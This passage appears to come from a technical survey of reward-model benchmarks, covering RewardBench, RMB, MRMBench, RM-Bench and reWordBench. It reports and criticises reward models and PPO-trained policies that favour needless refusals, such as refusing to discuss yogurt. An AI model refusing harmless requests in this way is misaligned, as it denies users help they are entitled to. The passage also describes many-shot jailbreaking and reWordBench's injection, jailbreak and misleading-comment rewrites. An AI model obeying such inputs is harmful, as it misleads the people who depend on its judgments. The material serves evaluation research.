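The code pairs in Reasoning often differ by only one or two tokens, so a reward model cannot easily pick the right answer by style. The mathematics pairs are easier to tell apart by style, because a person wrote the chosen solution and a language model wrote the rejected one. An Open Assistant model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 95.1% on them, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 67.3%. The smaller model is very unlikely to be better at mathematics, so it probably learned to recognise the format. Lambert and colleagues warn that the reasoning pairs may contain such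 cues.

### The scoring rule and the prior sets

A reward model's score in each section is its pairwise accuracy. Every pair counts equally, except that mathematics and code each make up half of Reasoning. The overall score also includes a fifth section, Prior Sets, at half weight:

score = (Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning + 0.5 × Prior Sets) / 4.5.

The best model in the paper was ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Its overall score is (96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0. Since Safety has about twice as many pairs as Chat, one Safety pair changes the overall score about half as much as one Chat pair.

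Prior Sets is the average of four older tests: Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, a filtered part of SHP, OpenAI's summaries, and a small Anthropic set on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Lambert and colleagues halved its weight because the data are noisy and the tasks poorly defined. According to the leaderboard's documentation on Hugging Face, another reason is that developers could raise their scores by training on the matching training sets.

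Some models have no result for Prior Sets, so their overall score is the mean of the other four sections. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge, is one of these. Its score of 88.1 appears to be only 0.9 points behind ArmoRM's, which includes Prior Sets. On the same four sections, ArmoRM would have scored 90.8, a lead of 2.7 points.

Models trained with DPO did badly on the prior sets. Among the 20 best open models, the DPO models scored between 48.4 and 55.7%, while models trained specifically as reward models scored between 71.4 and 75.3%. Tülu 2 70B, Ai2's own DPO model, scored 97.5% on Chat and 51.6% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, and a table could list either figure under "helpfulness".

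Lambert and colleagues do not determine the cause. Some of the reward models had trained on the same collections, but the Starling models had not, and Starling-RM-34B still scored 71.4%. DPO alone does not explain the failure either, because DPO models from the company Contextual AI scored 58 to 68% on SHP.

DPO models also depend heavily on having the right reference model. Lambert and colleagues rescored 14 of them by the probability of each answer, without dividing by the reference model's probability. The average over the four main sections fell by 4.5 to 18 points, and the Safety score fell by 9.8 to 48.7 points. With a similar but wrong reference model, results dropped to around chance.

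### What the 740 safety pairs reward

The Safety section has five subsets:

- **Refusals Dangerous** and **Refusals Offensive** (100 pairs each): the chosen answer is a refusal written by GPT-3.5, and the rejected one is a harmful answer from a model without safety restrictions.
- **XSTest Should Refuse** (154 pairs): the prompt is unsafe, and the chosen answer refuses at least part of it.
- **Do Not Answer** (136 pairs): the prompt is one that a responsible model should not answer, and only the rejected answer is harmful.
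- **XSTest Should Respond** (250 pairs): the prompt is harmless but contains alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a computer process. The chosen answer helps, and the rejected one refuses.

The last subset penalises needless refusals, which Anthropic Harmless and Meta Safety did not test separately. It also makes the average hard to interpret. If the harmless answers in Do Not Answer count as refusals, then 490 of the 740 pairs reward refusing and 250 reward complying. A reward model that always prefers the refusal scores

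490 / 740 = 66.2%,

and one that always prefers compliance scores

250 / 740 = 33.8%.

Neither model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, yet their scores are 32 points apart. A model that is right on 66% of the pairs in every subset would have nearly the same average as the one that always prefers refusal, even though it has partly learned to distinguish them.

The averages in the paper are even more favourable to refusal, because they seem to contain an error. Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model used as an LLM judge, has a published Safety score of 69.2, but weighting its five subset scores by the numbers of pairs above gives 73.0. Swapping the sizes of the two XSTest subsets, so that Should Refuse counts as 250 pairs and Should Respond as 154, gives the published figure. The documentation on Hugging Face also lists the sizes in this swapped order. The results show that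 Should Respond has 250 pairs, since almost all scores on it are multiples of 0.4%, which is one pair in 250. The version of *RewardBench* published in 2025 repeats the averages.

With the swapped weights, a reward model that always prefers refusal scores 79.2%, and one that always prefers compliance scores 20.8%. The table shows the effect on the accuracy of six models, in percent. The last column uses the actual numbers of pairs.

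| Model | Refusals Dangerous | Refusals Offensive | Should Refuse | Do Not Answer | Should Respond | Safety, published weights | Safety, actual counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers refusal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 79.2 | 66.2 |
| Always prefers compliance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 20.8 | 33.8 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 79.4 | 87.2 | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 84.0 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 61.8 | 93.6 | 88.2 | 87.7 |
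| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 90.4 | 41.6 | 76.3 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 64.0 | 66.5 | 67.9 | 45.6 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.0 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 25.0 | 61.0 | 51.3 | 25.7 | 92.4 | 52.9 | 58.2 |
| SteamSHP-XL | 3.0 | 3.0 | 20.1 | 16.9 | 88.0 | 29.0 | 37.8 |

Qwen1.5-14B-Chat leads Llama-3-70B-Instruct by 7.1 points in the published averages but trails it by 1.8 when the averages are weighted by the actual counts. If the 490 pairs where refusal is the correct response and the 250 where compliance is correct each made up half of the score, Llama would lead by about 15 points, 78.9 to 64.0. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on the weights.

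Even with the error corrected, the average would still depend on how many usable pairs Ai2 found. For example, Ai2 left out 46 unsafe XSTest prompts because every model it tried had refused them. The Should Respond score has to be read separately from the other four subset scores. A developer can then decide how much each kind of mistake matters. Needless refusals would be the bigger worry for a homework helper whose users rarely ask for anything harmful.

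### Three patterns of refusal

Lambert and colleagues describe three patterns in these results. ArmoRM and Starling-RM-34B mostly score refusals higher for harmful requests and helpful answers higher for harmless ones. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a DPO model from Alibaba, tends to score refusals higher for both kinds of request. It was right on 80 to 93% of the pairs in the subsets that reward refusal, but it chose the refusal 58% of the time on harmless prompts with alarming words. Zephyr-7B-Gemma, another DPO model, and UltraRM-13B, a reward model built for helpfulness, tend to score compliance higher for both kinds of request.

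A reward model can score well overall and still do badly on one subset. Starling-RM-34B was right on 97.4% of the Should Refuse pairs but only 61.8% of the Do Not Answer pairs. GPT-4o had a similar gap, at 96.8% and 58.1%. In the two Refusals subsets, GPT-3.5 wrote all the chosen answers and one unrestricted model wrote all the rejected ones, so a reward model might do well by recognising a typical refusal. The chosen answers in Do Not Answer come from several models and need only be harmless, which may make them harder to recognise.

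Training data can change how a reward model judges refusals. According to Lambert and colleagues, Zephyr-7B-alpha and Zephyr-7B-beta differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data, and they link the difference in Safety to the removal of refusals. Alpha was right on 58% of the Refusals Offensive pairs and 79.2% of the Should Refuse pairs, while beta was right on 32% and 61.7%. On Should Respond, alpha scored 96.8% and beta 97.6%. Beta also scored higher on Chat, 95.3% against 91.6%, so a developer who looked only at Chat would have picked the version that was worse at judging responses to harmful requests.

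### High Chat scores with low Safety scores

Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 97.6% on Chat and 69.2% on Safety, or 73.0% on Safety with the actual counts. It was weak on harmful requests, preferring the harmful answer in about a third of the pairs from the two Refusals subsets.

A reward model can score much higher on Chat than on Safety. RM-Mistral-7B and RM-Gemma-7B, two reward models from the same developer, both scored 96.9% on Chat, but they scored 87.1% and 52.7% on Safety, respectively. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat showed the reverse pattern, with 57.3% on Chat and 76.3% on Safety.

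A reward model may score low on one section by design. PKU-Alignment, a research group at Peking University, released one Beaver model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, much as Meta had trained two reward models for Llama 2. The helpfulness model got 81.8% on Chat and 29.4% on Safety, and the harm model got 61.7% and 81.8%. Their overall scores, 45.4 and 59.8, look poor because RewardBench tests each model on every section. Lambert and colleagues say that when a system uses separate models for separate tasks, each should be judged on the sections it controls. Even on Safety, though, the harm model mostly favors refusals, scoring 99 to 100% on three of the subsets and 35.2% on Should Respond.

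Answer length may also explain some of the gaps. Lambert and colleagues designed most of RewardBench so that the chosen answer is no longer than the rejected one, but the documentation on Hugging Face shows three exceptions. In two Chat subsets, which contain 195 of the 358 Chat pairs, the chosen text is at least three times as long on average, counting the prompt, and it is also longer in Should Respond. In the four subsets that reward refusal, the rejected text is 1.5 to 3 times as long. A reward model that preferred long answers would therefore do well on Chat and Should Respond and badly on harmful requests, much like UltraRM-13B and Zephyr-7B-Gemma.

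Zephyr-7B-Gemma also scored 93.7% on a Chat subset whose answers have similar average lengths, so length cannot explain all of its results. But it scored only 17.4% on a Chat Hard subset where the rejected text is about twice as long as the chosen text. A low score on harmful requests may therefore come partly from a bias toward long answers, which a developer would fix differently from a lack of safety data.

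### From 89.0 to the mid-90s

The leaderboard changed quickly. Starling-RM-34B ranked first at launch but fifth among the open models in the paper's later table, and by the end of 2024 the best entries scored in the mid-90s. Comparing those scores with 89.0 overstates the gain, because averages over the four main sections run higher than scores that include Prior Sets. ArmoRM's published average on those four sections was 90.8, so a score of 95 is a gain of about 4 points rather than 6.

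Most of that gain must have come from Chat Hard and Safety. ArmoRM would need 16.8 more points in total to raise its four-section average from 90.8 to 95. Perfect scores on Chat and Reasoning would add only 5.8, leaving at least 11 for the other two sections. Such a rise could come from better judgment of trick questions and harmful requests, or from test prompts that had leaked into training data.

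A test is saturated when so many models score near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Chat was already saturated by the time of the 2024 paper. The 11 best open models all scored between 96.6 and 99.4% on it, while their Safety scores ranged from 69.2 to 92.2% and their Chat Hard scores from 50.7 to 76.8%. The best model on Chat got 356 of 358 pairs right, and ArmoRM got 347. A difference of nine pairs is weak evidence for choosing a reward model, and even a perfect model would get only two more pairs right than the best one did.

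The same happens to the overall score in the mid-90s. A model with 97% on Chat, 88% on Chat Hard, 94% on Safety and 98% on Reasoning averages 94.25, with a standard error of about 0.5 points if all pairs are independent. By Wang's rule of thumb, a lead of less than about 1 point over a similar model could be luck. The uncertainty is actually larger, because the code pairs use the same 164 problems in six programming languages. Neighbouring places at the top of such a leaderboard are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than the other.

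Labeling mistakes in the test also matter more as scores rise. If 2% of the labels were wrong, they would account for less than a fifth of the errors for a model scoring 89%, but up to two fifths for one scoring 95%. A model could score above 98% only by agreeing with some of the wrong labels.

None of these scores measures how good a chat model would be after training with the reward model. Lambert and colleagues call measuring the link between the scores and the trained model's quality a crucial next step, and say that experiments with best-of-N and PPO were under way.

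## RMB and the measurement of harmlessness apart from helpfulness

RewardBench reports four scores, one of them for safety. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) returns to the two-way split of HH-RLHF and Llama 2 and covers each half in more detail. It divides helpfulness into 37 scenarios, such as technical translation and supportive conversation, and harmlessness into 12, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. It reports more than 18,000 preference pairs, but its tables add up to 17,131, with 10,067 for helpfulness and 7,064 for harmlessness.

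### How the pairs got their labels

Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. To keep the difficult ones, Zhou and colleagues dropped helpfulness prompts that Vicuna-7B, a weak chat model, answered well, and harmlessness prompts that an early Mistral model answered safely. Fourteen language models, from Qwen1.5-1.8B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then wrote the answers.

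To label the answers, GPT-4 Turbo listed up to five features that a good answer to the prompt should have, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 by how many of those features it had. Zhou and colleagues paired answers to the same prompt whose scores differed, but by less than 2.5 points. They could pair a 5 with a 3 but not with a 1, so RMB has few of the easy pairs that raise scores on other benchmarks.

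When two answers are equally harmless, the harmlessness labels favor the one with more guidance, so a refusal does not always win. The preprint *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. In one, a user asks how to make a murder look like an accident, and a one-line refusal beats a list of instructions. In the other, a user wants an ex-partner's new address, and the same kind of refusal loses to an answer that stresses the ex-partner's privacy and suggests a lawyer for legitimate matters such as shared children.

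To check the labels, three annotators judged 200 randomly chosen pairs. They agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. Agreement was 89.1% on RewardBench's safety pairs, probably because choosing between a refusal and a harmful answer is easier. Twelve of the 19 models in RMB's results matched the helpfulness labels more often than the annotators did. Above about 75%, a higher score may therefore reflect closer agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people.

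### One winner against several losers

RMB also has a best-of-N test, made up of 3,786 lists. Each list contains a prompt, a winning answer and at least two losing answers that GPT-4 Turbo had scored lower. A reward model passes only if it prefers the winner to every loser:

best-of-N accuracy = lists on which the winner beats all losers / all lists.

Starling-RM-34B was right on 79.5% of the harmlessness pairs and passed 67.4% of the harmlessness lists. If each list had two losers and the comparisons were independent, it would have passed about 63% (0.795 × 0.795), but comparisons that share a winner are not independent. A scalar reward model that assigned scores at random would pass at most a third of the lists, and an LLM judge that chose at random in each comparison would pass at most a quarter.

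The table shows accuracy in percent for eight of the 19 models. Eurus-RM-7B, Starling-RM-34B and ArmoRM are trained reward models, and the others are general chat models used as LLM judges.

| Model | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, lists | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8 | 70.5 | 76.4 | 51.8 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 81.8 | 67.9 | 69.3 | 54.3 |
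| Mistral Large | 81.7 | 67.8 | 72.5 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 81.0 | 64.5 | 78.9 | 64.9 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 78.7 | 63.6 | 66.3 | 49.7 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 77.4 | 60.4 | 79.5 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3 | 53.6 | 66.1 | 29.9 |

On harmlessness, LLM judges' scores fell 22 points from pairs to lists, while those of trained reward models fell 16. Zhou and colleagues mention that LLM judges sometimes gave a neutral verdict on harmful material because of their own safety rules, which may partly explain the larger drop. On erotica, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Starling had similar accuracy on pairs (71.7% and 75.1%), but Claude passed only 25.3% of the lists, compared with 59.6% for Starling. Partial credit for neutral verdicts on pairs would produce such a gap, but the published formula gives none. Either way, an LLM judge can score low on harmlessness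 by declining to judge, even if it doesn't prefer harmful answers.

Two of the published harmlessness scores look wrong. Skywork's two critic models, which are LLM judges trained to compare answers, have the same scores on pairs as on lists, 61.4% for the larger model and 57.8% for the smaller. Zhou and colleagues infer from this that such models are relatively good at the best-of-N test. But in the preprint's breakdown by scenario, the larger model is right on at least 79.3% of the pairs in every scenario, so its average cannot be 61.4%. Someone probably entered the list scores twice. Replacing the larger model's pair score with any average of its scenario scores would lift it from tenth place overall into the top six.

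### How far the two rankings part

Claude 3.5 Sonnet led on helpfulness, followed by Eurus-RM-7B and Mistral Large. GPT-4o led on harmlessness, followed by Starling-RM-34B and Qwen2-72B-Instruct. GPT-4o's lead over Starling on the harmlessness lists is only 0.8 points. With 1,677 lists, each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so either model could be better.

Claude ranked fourth of 19 on harmlessness when tested on pairs and twelfth when tested on lists. Zhou and colleagues ranked ten strong models by their list scores and found a correlation of −0.57 between the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings, where −1 means opposite orders and 1 means the same order. They conclude that a reward model can hardly be competitive at both.

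The data support a weaker conclusion. With ten models, a rank correlation has to be beyond about ±0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. Choosing the ten for their high overall averages also pushes the correlation down, because a model that is weak on one half can reach a high average only by being strong on the other. This tends to create an apparent trade-off among the leaders. Across all 19 models, the correlation of the list scores is +0.55, so models better at judging helpfulness were usually better at judging harmlessness too. The order near the top still differs between the two, so a developer choosing among good models needs both scores.

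RMB also ranks some models differently from RewardBench. ArmoRM was slightly ahead of Starling on RewardBench's Safety section but 13 points behind it on RMB's harmlessness pairs. Many of ArmoRM's errors were on erotica, where it got 51.1% of the pairs right, compared with 85.3% for risky financial, medical or legal advice. Eurus-RM-7B had an even wider gap, with 48.3% and 89.3%. Erotica makes up 14% of the harmlessness pairs, more than any other scenario except non-violent crime. A developer who permits erotic fiction would want different labels for many of those pairs, and could get a different ranking by leaving them out.

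### The link to downstream results

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether RMB's rankings predict how useful a reward model is for selecting answers. They used each trained reward model to pick the best of five answers, then graded the picks with external benchmarks. MixEval, its harder version and Arena-Hard measured helpfulness, and AdvBench measured resistance to harmful requests. RMB's rankings correlated positively with the results, generally more strongly for list scores than for pair scores. RewardBench's rankings correlated poorly with the same results.

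This is modest evidence in favour of testing with lists. RMB's main results include only eight trained reward models, and with eight models a rank correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. The average correlations plotted for each outside test are no higher than 0.6. The downstream task was also a form of best-of-N, so it resembled the list test more than the pair test. Zhou and colleagues did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, which they considered too slow and unstable for this purpose.

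AdvBench contains harmful requests, so a reward model that always picked a refusal would do well on it. Neither RMB's harmlessness score nor this check of it shows whether a reward model would also make a chatbot refuse innocent questions.

### A reward for refusing to discuss yogurt

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, ran into exactly this problem. They were training a chat model to follow a stated balance between goals, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". They used PPO with two small reward models, one trained on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and the other on the helpfulness half. The reward for an answer was the weighted sum

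reward = w × harmlessness score + (1 − w) × helpfulness score,

where w is the weight on harmlessness. When w was high, the policies refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model gave these refusals high scores. A second harmlessness model, which Lee and colleagues had kept out of training, penalized the same answers.

The weight w on harmlessness can determine whether a refusal gets a higher reward than a good answer. In a made-up example, a refusal to discuss yogurt scores 2 on harmlessness and −2 on helpfulness, while a good answer scores 0 and 2. With w = 0.8, the refusal's reward is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 and the good answer's is 0.4, so PPO makes refusals more likely. With w = 0.2, the rewards are −1.2 and 1.6.

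Meta's rule for Llama 2 would have handled this question better. A question about yogurt would not have been tagged as risky, and a refusal would almost certainly have had a safety score above 0.15. The reward would then have been the helpfulness score alone, so the refusal would have gained nothing from being safe.

The way Anthropic collected the data may explain why the reward model favours such refusals, though Lee and colleagues do not investigate this. Crowdworkers on the harmlessness task were trying to provoke bad behaviour, so refusing was usually a good reply. The resulting pairs would include few cases where refusing was the worse choice, and a model trained only on them could learn to favour refusals whether or not the prompt is harmful.

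The two reward models also disagreed far more often than chance would produce. Lee and colleagues used both to score answers from a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The reward models put only 26.0% of answer pairs in the same order on HH-RLHF prompts, and 26.1% on prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions meant to test safety. Two unrelated models would agree on about 50%. HH-RLHF includes many innocent requests, so agreement should have been higher there if the harmlessness model penalized useful answers only when the request was harmful.

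The conflict over refusals did not appear on BeaverTails, even though Lee and colleagues trained with the same two reward models. They explain that BeaverTails prompts are genuinely harmful, so refusing is the correct response and both harmlessness models reward it. The reward model had the same fault in both experiments, but the BeaverTails prompts rarely exposed it. The explanation does not fit every prompt. In one, the user asks which animals they can hunt for fun, and the policy refused to answer when all the weight was on harmlessness. With equal weights, it named some animals and advised checking local laws, which is surely the better reply where hunting is legal.

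The finding concerns one small reward model, and Lee and colleagues do not report how often the policies refused harmless questions. The second harmlessness model may also be biased, but refusing the yogurt question is clearly a mistake regardless of how any model scores it.

### Which cells a safety test set must fill

The table sorts answers by the type of prompt and the type of response.

| Prompt | Full answer | Refusal with safe guidance | Bare refusal |
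|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (the health benefits of yogurt) | Best response | Needless refusal | Needless refusal |
| Harmful (how to disguise a murder) | Harmful response | Safe, and often the best response | Safe response |

Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt, so they come from the same row. Pairs that set a full answer against a refusal test whether a reward model can detect harm in the bottom row and needless refusals in the top row. A safety test set must have pairs from both rows to catch a reward model that scores refusals higher regardless of the prompt.

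Most of the harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF and RMB fall in the bottom row. RMB also includes pairs that compare a bare refusal with one that offers guidance, and a model that prefers the shortest refusal would lose some points on these. RMB's helpfulness half has ordinary prompts, but Zhou and colleagues do not report how many of the rejected answers there are refusals. RewardBench has pairs in both rows, so a model that always prefers the refusal scores 66.2% on its Safety section instead of 100%. RewardBench 2 has a new safety subset.

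The top row should include plain questions as well as ones that sound alarming. RewardBench's harmless safety prompts all sound alarming, so a reward model could do well on them and still give high scores to refusals of plain questions. The two rows also need separate scores, because an average of the two would be hard to interpret, as RewardBench's Safety average is.

### MRMBench and what a reward model represents

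MRMBench, from *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), separates harmlessness from helpfulness without using preference pairs. A scalar reward model first turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and a final layer converts these into a score. Huo and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the representation. If the probe can distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, the representation must contain information about harm.

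They train separate probes for six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that grades the severity of harm in each answer, and the other labels from HelpSteer. The easy version of the test has two classes per quality, such as harmful and harmless. The hard version has three and separates minor from severe harm.

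On the easy version, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 90.9% for harmlessness and 71.1% for helpfulness, while UltraRM-13B scored 54.5% and 74.5%. UltraRM's harmlessness score is close to what a probe could get by labeling every answer harmless, since 53% of the training examples have that label. This is consistent with its tendency to favor compliant answers on RewardBench. RM-Gemma-2B scored almost the same as UltraRM, at 54.5% and 71.7%.

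Huo and colleagues found that no reward model ranked high on all six qualities, but their results do not show that harmlessness and helpfulness exclude each other. GPM had the best harmlessness score in their main table and the third-best helpfulness score, which fits the positive correlation between the two scores across all of RMB's models.

A high probe score shows that information about harm is available to the reward model, but not how the model uses it. The final layer could fail to use it or could give harmful answers higher scores. The harmlessness labels also depend only on whether the answer contains harm, so a refusal to discuss yogurt would count as harmless. The reward model that Lee and colleagues used might do well on this probe.

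Huo and colleagues then tested whether probe scores predict the results of PPO. They trained ten reward models from two language models, on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs, and trained a policy with each. For every quality they report, the correlation between the probe score and the policy's win rate against the untrained policy was above 0.8. For overall quality, MRMBench's correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.34 for RewardBench.

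These ten reward models differed mainly in size and amount of training data. More data probably improves both the representation and the policy, so a strong correlation is easier to get among these models than among models from different developers, who also use different kinds of data. The harmlessness result is also limited by how Huo and colleagues measured it. They used XSTest, the source of RewardBench's harmless questions that sound alarming, but asked the judge only which response contained less harmful content. A policy that refused to explain how to kill a computer process could win that comparison and would be very unlikely to lose it.

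## RM-Bench and the problem of length and style

On some test sets, a scorer that only measures the length of an answer does as well as a large reward model. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, tested reward models on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two unnamed chatbots and pick the better answer. On the 5,195 hard prompts, a scorer that always prefers the longer answer matched the users' choices 59.8% of the time. Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which has 340 billion parameters, matched them 59.3% of the time, a difference smaller than the standard error of about 0.7 points. Of the 13 trained reward models, five scored below the length-only scorer, and the best, Athene-RM-70B, reached 66.6%.

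Where the longer answer usually wins, pairwise accuracy cannot distinguish a reward model that scores answers on content from one that rewards length. Users may have had good reasons to choose longer answers, since hard questions often need detail. Always choosing the longer answer gives 59.8% accuracy on these prompts, which is a more useful baseline than the 50% expected from guessing. Athene-RM-70B is 16.6 points more accurate than guessing but only 6.8 points more accurate than choosing the longer answer.

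Frick and colleagues also used questions whose answers a program can check, on which the length-only scorer averaged 46%. It scored 31% on a set of Python problems because the shorter answer was usually correct. Assuming no ties, a scorer that always preferred the shorter answer would have scored 69% on those problems, higher than all but one of the reward models and LLM judges tested. A test set can therefore reward a bias towards short answers as well as long ones.

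### How RM-Bench separates content from style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) is a test that varies the correctness and style of an answer independently, across chat, code, mathematics and safety. For chat, the researchers had GPT-4o answer factual questions and then insert an error into each answer. They got it to insert the errors through many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of behaviour that a model would normally avoid, in this case 23 examples of corrupted sentences. Human annotators checked that the original answer was correct and the altered one wrong.

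For code and mathematics, RM-Bench sampled several GPT-4o answers to each question and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. Each safety pair contains a refusal and a full answer. For harmful requests, GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored model wrote the harmful answer. For harmless requests that sound alarming, GPT-4o wrote both and was instructed to be overcautious in the refusal. The two kinds of request count equally in the safety score, so a reward model that always prefers refusals scores 50%, compared with 66.2% on RewardBench.

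Every answer comes in three styles. GPT-4o's usual answer is long and uses Markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. GPT-4o then removed the formatting to make a detailed plain-text version, and summarized that to make a concise one. In chat, the correct answers average 423, 351 and 40 tokens in these three styles. Three correct and three wrong versions give nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three groups:

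- **easy**: the correct answer has the more elaborate style;
- **normal**: both answers have the same style;
- **hard**: the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

One prompt asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer explains that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". Suppose a reward model scores the correct answer 4.5, 4.8 and 5.0 in the three styles, from concise to Markdown, and the wrong answer 4.4, 4.6 and 4.7. The grid would be:

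| Correct answer | Wrong, concise (4.4) | Wrong, detailed (4.6) | Wrong, Markdown (4.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise (4.5) | pass (normal) | fail (hard) | fail (hard) |
| Detailed (4.8) | pass (easy) | pass (normal) | pass (hard) |
| Markdown (5.0) | pass (easy) | pass (easy) | pass (normal) |

This model scores 100% on easy, 100% on normal and 33% on hard. An error lowers a response's score, but the extra detail usually raises it by more. These invented scores resemble a real case. URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a one-sentence correct answer about the cat 4.48 and the same sentence with the wrong term 4.47. The wrong answer scored 4.66 when it also had a vague closing clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics.

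A scorer that always preferred the more elaborate style would get 100% on easy, about 50% on normal and 0% on hard. One that always preferred the plainer style would get 0%, 50% and 100%. A high score on hard is therefore a good sign only if the score on easy is high too.

### Hard scores in chat and safety

The table shows accuracy in percent for seven of the nearly 40 models that Liu and colleagues tested. The last two columns give the hard scores for the two kinds of safety request.

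| Model | Chat, easy | Chat, normal | Chat, hard | Harmless requests, hard | Harmful requests, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 | 89.6 | 97.2 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 91.1 | 78.5 | 43.9 | 80.9 | 97.3 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 86.2 | 75.4 | 52.1 | 65.8 | 95.9 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 92.4 | 73.4 | 23.7 | 53.5 | 95.4 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 93.3 | 69.6 | 16.8 | 66.7 | 81.5 |
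| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 72.9 | 82.7 | 80.3 | 94.1 | 95.7 |
| SteerLM-70B | 41.4 | 60.5 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 74.9 |

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall average, 70.1%, but only 46.6% on the hard comparisons, which Liu and colleagues emphasize is worse than guessing. The 46.6% is an average of very different results: 93.4% in safety, 33.9% in chat, 30.7% in code and 28.4% in mathematics. Style misled this model when the error was subtle, but rarely when the choice was between refusing and complying.

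Other models were less reliable on harmless requests. InternLM2-20B-Reward scored 94.7% when the helpful answer had the more elaborate style, but 53.5% when the refusal did. A long, well-formatted refusal that suggests other activities can score higher than a short useful answer. This preference for needless refusals would not show up in a test with only one style of refusal.

Among the 13 models with the best overall scores, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored highest on hard chat comparisons, though it only tied with the length-only scorer on Chatbot Arena's hard prompts. It may have matched fewer of the users' votes there partly because it gave less weight to length. SteerLM-70B did better on hard chat comparisons than on easy ones, which is more likely a sign of a preference for short answers than of good judgment.

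Four reward models trained from the same language model, on 60,000 pairs each, show how much the bias depends on the training data. The one trained on Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 scored 87.6% on easy chat comparisons, 54.3% on normal and 12.6% on hard, close to the pattern expected from scoring on style alone. The one trained on HH-RLHF scored 61.2%, 59.7% and 52.8%, so style had little effect on it. The difference was even larger for harmful requests. When a plainer refusal was paired with a more elaborate harmful answer, the model trained on HH-RLHF scored the refusal higher 88.3% of the time, and the model trained on Chatbot Arena votes did so 8.3% of the time.

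Liu and colleagues also compared these scores with the quality of policies trained with the four reward models using PPO. The correlation across mathematics, code and safety tasks was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51). This is weak evidence of a link, although they call the link strong. The p-values fit a sample of 12 points, presumably four reward models on three kinds of task, and points from the same reward model are not independent. The researchers also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, on the grounds that code answers tend to share a style. Being able to choose the measure for each task makes it easier to find a correlation.

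All these scores date from 2024, so they don't show how good current reward models are. The test is still in use. *AdaJudge* (2026), a paper on reward modelling, evaluates with the same nine comparisons and three accuracies.

### Changing the wording but not the meaning

RM-Bench varies only length and formatting. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of rewrite to RewardBench pairs, each designed to preserve which answer is better. It tested seven scalar reward models and three LLM judges, all among the strongest public models on the RewardBench leaderboard as of December 2024. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four of these models before and after seven of the rewrites.

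| Rewrite | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | InternLM2-20B-Reward | Skywork-Critic-70B (LLM judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append a random Twitter handle | 92 → 90 | 88 → 90 | 89 → 88 | 93 → 93 |
| Paraphrase prompt and answers | 91 → 75 | 85 → 73 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 84 → 60 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Put the chosen answer before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91 → 82 | 87 → 44 | 92 → 83 | 95 → 81 |
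| Swap the format of the final answer (mathematics) | 95 → 73 | 98 → 91 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| Add "# bad" to each line of correct code and "# good" to wrong code | 93 → 22 | 86 → 15 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |
| Put a harmful request inside a jailbreak prompt | 91 → 90 | 87 → 75 | 87 → 32 | 92 → 89 |

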